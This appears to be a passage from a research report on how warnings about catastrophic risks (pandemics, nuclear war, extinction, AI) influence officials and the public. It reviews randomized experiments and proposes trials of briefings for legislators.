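In a 2026 progress report on how governments manage critical risks, the OECD called on them to move beyond "reactive crisis management" and to anticipate and coordinate more, according to the summary in TRFT Library & Knowledge Service's *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* (2026). OECD members had adopted a recommendation with much the same aims in 2014, so agreement on the principle has not been enough.

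### Owners, budgets and duties to respond

Warnings seem more likely to lead to action when someone is responsible for the problem, has money to deal with it and must report on the result. Britain's Biological Security Strategy has all three. It sets out 15 outcomes, the government has committed £1.83 billion to a network of biosecurity centres, and officials publish an annual progress report. The Cabinet Office says departments are on track to meet all the medium-term commitments by 2028, though this is the government's assessment of its own work.

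In a smaller recent case, a warning led to more research. The government published an assessment of how the collapse of ecosystems abroad could threaten British security, then commissioned a three-year programme on indicators and early warning systems. The programme funds work to track the danger, but it doesn't yet protect food supplies.

In other cases, one of the arrangements was missing. Nobody was responsible for the actions from Exercise Alice, Britain's rehearsal for a coronavirus outbreak, and officials left much of the work undone. NASA was responsible for the search for smaller asteroids and had a legal deadline, but lacked the telescopes to meet it.

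A duty to respond works best when people can measure whether the response is adequate. The Climate Change Committee, the model that peers suggested for resilience, advises on limits to greenhouse gas emissions and reviews how well Britain is adapting to a hotter climate. Ministers must answer its reports on both. Britain has met its first three legally binding emissions budgets, but in 2025 the committee still described preparations for the effects of climate change as inadequate. Adaptation has no comparable national limit against which to judge a government. Cheaper renewable power and the decline of coal also cut emissions, so the budgets don't account for the whole reduction.

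None of these comparisons used random assignment. Governments tend to give owners and money to risks they already take seriously, so their concern may explain both why a risk has an owner and a budget and why they acted on it. Finland, whose national defence courses the 2026 Lords committee wants Britain to copy, has a parliamentary committee for the future and a long tradition of preparing for emergencies. It also has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia. Another country that copied the committee and the courses might not have the same reason to take them seriously.

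The British government could measure the effect of scrutiny at little cost by choosing at random which half of its 23 emergency capabilities independent experts examine first. After a year, it could compare how many agreed improvements departments had completed in each half. With so few capabilities, the trial would detect only a large difference, and departments in the second half might improve because they knew their turn was coming. But random selection would separate the effect of scrutiny from that of ministers' existing priorities, which no audit has yet been able to do.

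## Experiments that gave information to officials and the public

In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who receives a piece of information. Those who receive it and those who don't should then be alike on average in everything else, including how much they already cared about the subject, so any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the information or to chance.

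### Brazilian mayors and a reminder letter

The best evidence that research can change what officials do comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 mayors at a convention for new and re-elected mayors in late 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described the findings of earlier trials, such as one in Peru where a simple reminder had raised tax compliance by 10%. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

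Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and they may have been keener than the rest. The researchers therefore compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and scaled up the difference:

effect of attending = (adoption among invited − adoption among others) ÷ share of invited who attended

In the comparison group, 31.7% of municipalities used reminders. An invitation to the session raised that share by about 3.9 percentage points. Dividing this by 0.379, the share of invitees who attended, gives an estimated effect of 10.3 points for attending. The standard error of that estimate was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. Attending probably increased the use of reminders, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

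Mayors and their tax staff gave similar accounts of whether the municipality sent reminder letters. The staff of mayors who attended also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters worked, so the information seems to have spread through the town hall.

The policy was unusually easy to adopt. Reminder letters are cheap, several trials had shown that they work, and they bring in money while the mayor is still in office. They offend few people, and a mayor can simply order them. By contrast, a government that stockpiles food against a global crop failure has to pay now for a benefit that may never be visible. Hjort and colleagues warn that evidence may have less effect on policies that are expensive, technically difficult or politically sensitive. A similar session on a catastrophic risk would probably achieve less.

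The researchers also could not rule out that a recommendation without any evidence would have worked as well. If so, that would be encouraging for horizon scanners, who often have little evidence to present.

### How officials weigh uncertain evidence

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found that, before seeing any evidence, policymakers were more confident than researchers about the effects of aid programmes, despite knowing less about them. The experiment had 400 participants, mostly from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations.

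Vivalt and Coville compared the participants with an ideal reasoner who combines old beliefs and new results according to how uncertain each is:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new result − old estimate)

k = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

V₁ is the variance of the old belief, a measure of its uncertainty, and V₂ is the variance of the new result. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points and a new study finds 4. If the two are equally uncertain, k is 0.5 and the official should now expect 3. If the study's variance is nine times that of the official's belief, k is 0.1 and the official should expect only 2.2.

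Each participant gave an estimate, saw invented results that were better or worse than it, and then estimated again. Participants moved their estimates further towards better results than towards worse ones. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were, although this finding was statistically significant in only some tests. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies a typical participant would think a programme about 9% more effective than the ideal reasoner would, and would give a range of likely effects 31% too narrow. They found no significant difference in these biases between policymakers and researchers.

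A warning of catastrophe is bad news and very uncertain. Officials who discount bad news would take it too lightly, while those who overlook uncertainty might take a weak warning too seriously. This experiment doesn't show which tendency would be stronger, because participants judged the benefits of aid programmes rather than threats.

Participants did respond sensibly to uncertainty when real money was involved. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of them to divide funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and carried out one randomly selected person's choice. People who saw less certain results for cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less of the money to them and 5.7 points more to research. Funding research is also often the right first response to an uncertain threat.

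Participants also took more account of uncertainty when they saw the number of people in a study than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. Horizon scanners might similarly do better to report that 18 of 25 experts thought an issue plausible than to publish a measure of agreement such as Kendall's W.

No published experiment appears to have briefed legislators on AI, biological or nuclear risk and then tracked what they did. Experiments on the public are far more common, and most measured people's opinions immediately after they had read something.

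### How people judge human extinction

Most people think that human extinction would be bad, but without prompting few see it as a special kind of disaster. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Large majorities ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. People who think mainly about the victims will usually choose the first difference, because it involves more deaths, while those who think mainly about humanity's lost future will choose the second.

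Participants received different versions of the question at random. The table shows the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater, among 1,251 British and 855 American participants who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
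| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and extremely happy future | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the unprompted version were statistically significant except the American result for sterility. A few sentences about the long term doubled the share of people who saw extinction as uniquely bad. But the reminder included an explicit request to consider the long term, so some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

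Schubert and colleagues also asked the same question of 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Among those who saw the unprompted version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 of 28 chose the second difference. Campaigners who talk about the loss of humanity's future may therefore be using an argument that moves them much more than it moves their audience.

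Changing what people believe about extinction doesn't necessarily change what they want governments to do. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Respondents ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight public issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. In separate experiments, the researchers tried two ways of raising its priority.

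In the first experiment, researchers asked half of the 1,000 American participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. All the participants then answered the same question about the death of everyone in the world. Those asked about the city first gave a median threshold of 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others. Yet when both groups weighed extinction against five ordinary issues, on a scale from −3 to +3, their average scores were 0.64 and 0.54. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −0.1 to 0.3, so a large effect is unlikely.

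In the second experiment, half of the 568 American participants took a 10 to 15 minute course on multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. They learned that an unlikely disaster can deserve priority if it would do enough harm. The course had no detectable effect on the priority they gave to preventing extinction. It also lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%, perhaps because it made them think more carefully about probabilities.

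Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. Fixed priorities could still be rational. Someone could think extinction is a serious risk and still prefer to spend money on hospitals, because governments know how to improve hospitals and the patients are ill now.

### Nuclear winter and support for retaliation

Information about a particular danger may have more effect when people can connect it to a specific decision. Ingram (2023) surveyed 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States for *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*. Half in each country answered questions about nuclear winter, then looked for a minute at two graphics on the famine it might cause. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, and said how they wanted their government to respond.

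In Britain, 157 of the 750 people who had not seen the graphics supported a nuclear strike on Russia, compared with 135 of the 750 who had. In the United States, the numbers were 158 and 131. CSER's *Opinion Poll Survey*, a summary from the Cambridge centre behind the poll, gives the reductions as 13% and 16%. These are relative figures; support was about three percentage points lower in Britain and four in the United States.

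Ingram describes the results as statistically significant. On these numbers, neither country's result is significant by itself at the usual 95% level, but the combined result is. Across both countries, support for retaliation fell by 3.3 points, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.1. The information probably reduced support, but perhaps by very little.

Ingram also highlights that the number of Democrats who supported a strike fell from 96 to 66, a larger fall than among Americans as a whole. Among other Americans, the number rose from 62 to 65. Republicans and independents may have found the information less persuasive, but differences between parts of a sample can easily arise by chance.

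Few participants knew much about nuclear winter beforehand. 3.2% of the British and 7.5% of the Americans said they had a good understanding of it from recent media or culture. Slightly more, 5.4% and 9.1%, said they had one from the debates of the 1980s. Carl Sagan's campaign therefore seems to have left some lasting knowledge, but only among a small minority.

Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* summarises a 2021 study by Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells, in which vivid descriptions of a nuclear attack's effects made Americans less willing to support one. An explicit risk of nuclear retaliation also reduced support.

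In a real crisis, though, people would also hear arguments for using nuclear weapons. Sagan and Valentino (2025) therefore studied messages alongside conflicting information in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account from CISAC, Sagan's research centre at Stanford, reports that Americans' attitudes can depend on both the arguments they meet and how the conflicting information is presented. A graphic shown for a minute in a survey, with no opposing argument, could have more effect than it would in a crisis.

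#### From public opinion to officials

Public opinion on nuclear weapons can also influence officials. The experiment in *Atomic responsiveness* involved 103 members of the British parliament, as well as 420 American and 406 British government employees in policy roles. Participants imagined that they were national security advisers and that Iran had killed thousands of their country's troops in an attack that included chemical weapons. Some read that 81% of the public would support a nuclear response, and others that 81% would oppose it.

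Among American government employees, 34% were likely to recommend a nuclear strike when the public opposed it and 57% when the public supported it. The share rose from 26% to 42% among British employees and from 19% to 35% among parliamentarians, although the last difference was not quite statistically significant. The effect was smaller in a second scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, and was statistically significant only among the British employees.

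These results suggest one way public awareness of a catastrophe could affect policy, but the effect may weaken at each step. In the Iran scenario, public support for a strike differed by at least 62 percentage points between the two versions, and the officials' support differed by 16 to 23 points. If officials respond in proportion, a 3.3-point fall in public support, as in Ingram's survey, would reduce their support by about one point. They might respond more strongly if the fall turned a majority into a minority.

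### Whether AI warnings crowd out present harms

Critics of warnings that AI could cause human extinction fear that such warnings distract people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, according to Hoes, who is quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the results. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms or AI's benefits.

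The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction. The University of Zurich, where Hoes and Gilardi work, quotes Gilardi as saying that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

The large sample makes this strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately displace other worries. It is weaker evidence about distraction in government, where time and staff are limited. A few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

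Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that warnings centred on extinction have not produced lasting public action. Their message tests support a focus on harms closer to people's lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This fits the priorities that Hoes and Gilardi found. But messages that raise concern about jobs may not increase support for measures against catastrophe. Voters could instead demand retraining or unemployment benefits, which would do little to stop an AI system from escaping human control.

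### Fear and something useful to do

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in public health. A 2015 meta-analysis of these "fear appeals" by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw such a message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

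Fear appeals had about twice as large an effect when the message also told people that they could do something effective (0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 without such a statement). They also worked better when they asked people to do something once, such as have a medical test, than when they asked for a repeated change in behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals reliably backfired, even when the message offered no remedy.

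This poses a problem for warnings about global catastrophes, because individuals can do little about most of them. Participants in Coleman and colleagues' study rated governments' ability to reduce extinction risk at 5.78 on a scale from 1 to 7, and that of typical citizens at 3.04. A person can respond to a warning that smoking causes cancer by quitting, but cannot personally stop a laboratory from making mirror bacteria.

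A warning could instead ask people to take one step that might influence a government, such as writing to their representative about a named bill. That would meet both conditions if people believed that their letter could help and that the bill would reduce the risk. Health experiments can't show whether this would work, because a person who acts on a health warning usually gets most of the benefit, while one letter about a global risk makes a tiny difference and everyone shares the benefit.

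### How to test a horizon scan

No published experiment appears to have randomised a horizon scan itself. Most of the experiments on the public measured opinions that committed people to nothing, minutes after they had read a message. Those opinions could fade within days and may never influence a vote. The Brazilian researchers avoided this weakness by checking what municipalities were doing up to two years later, and a trial with legislators could do the same.

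The organisers could randomly choose half the members of a legislature and give each a short briefing on a new scan's results, followed by a meeting. The other half would receive an equally long briefing on an unrelated subject, so that attention from experts could not explain any difference between the groups. Researchers who did not know each member's group would then count the members' questions, speeches and amendments on the scan's issues for several years. These are on the public record, so the results would not depend on anyone's memory.

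A second random draw could decide which briefings on the scan included a draft question and a costed proposal. If Kingdon is right that policy changes when someone has a solution ready, those briefings should lead to more amendments than briefings that only list threats.

To measure the effect on budgets, the organisers could randomise issues instead of legislators, because a legislature passes a single budget for everyone. If a scan produced 40 issues, they could brief the whole legislature on 20 chosen at random and hold back the other 20 for two years, then compare how much new money the government spent on each set. They would have to leave urgent threats out of the draw and report them at once. They would also need to check whether the government had moved money from the held-back issues to the briefed ones, which would exaggerate the benefit of the briefings.

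The small number of legislators seriously limits a trial's ability to detect effects. Suppose that in a chamber of 650, 5% of unbriefed members ask about one of the issues within a year, and that a briefing doubles the share to 10%. If every invited member accepted the briefing, a trial with 325 members in each group would have about a two-thirds chance of detecting the effect at the usual 95% confidence level. If only 38% accepted, as in Brazil, the share among invited members would rise to 6.9%, and the chance of detecting the effect would drop to about one in six.

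The organisers would need roughly 3,700 legislators to restore the original chance. No national parliament has that many, but the American state legislatures together have more than 7,000. State legislators also control some relevant policies, including much of public health and emergency planning, but not nuclear weapons.

Briefed members may pass the information on to colleagues in the comparison group, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were. Randomising whole states would reduce this problem but leave only 50 units to compare. As a compromise, researchers could vary the share of members briefed in each state, for instance from a tenth to a half. If unbriefed members asked more questions in states where more of their colleagues were briefed, the researchers could estimate how far the warning had spread.
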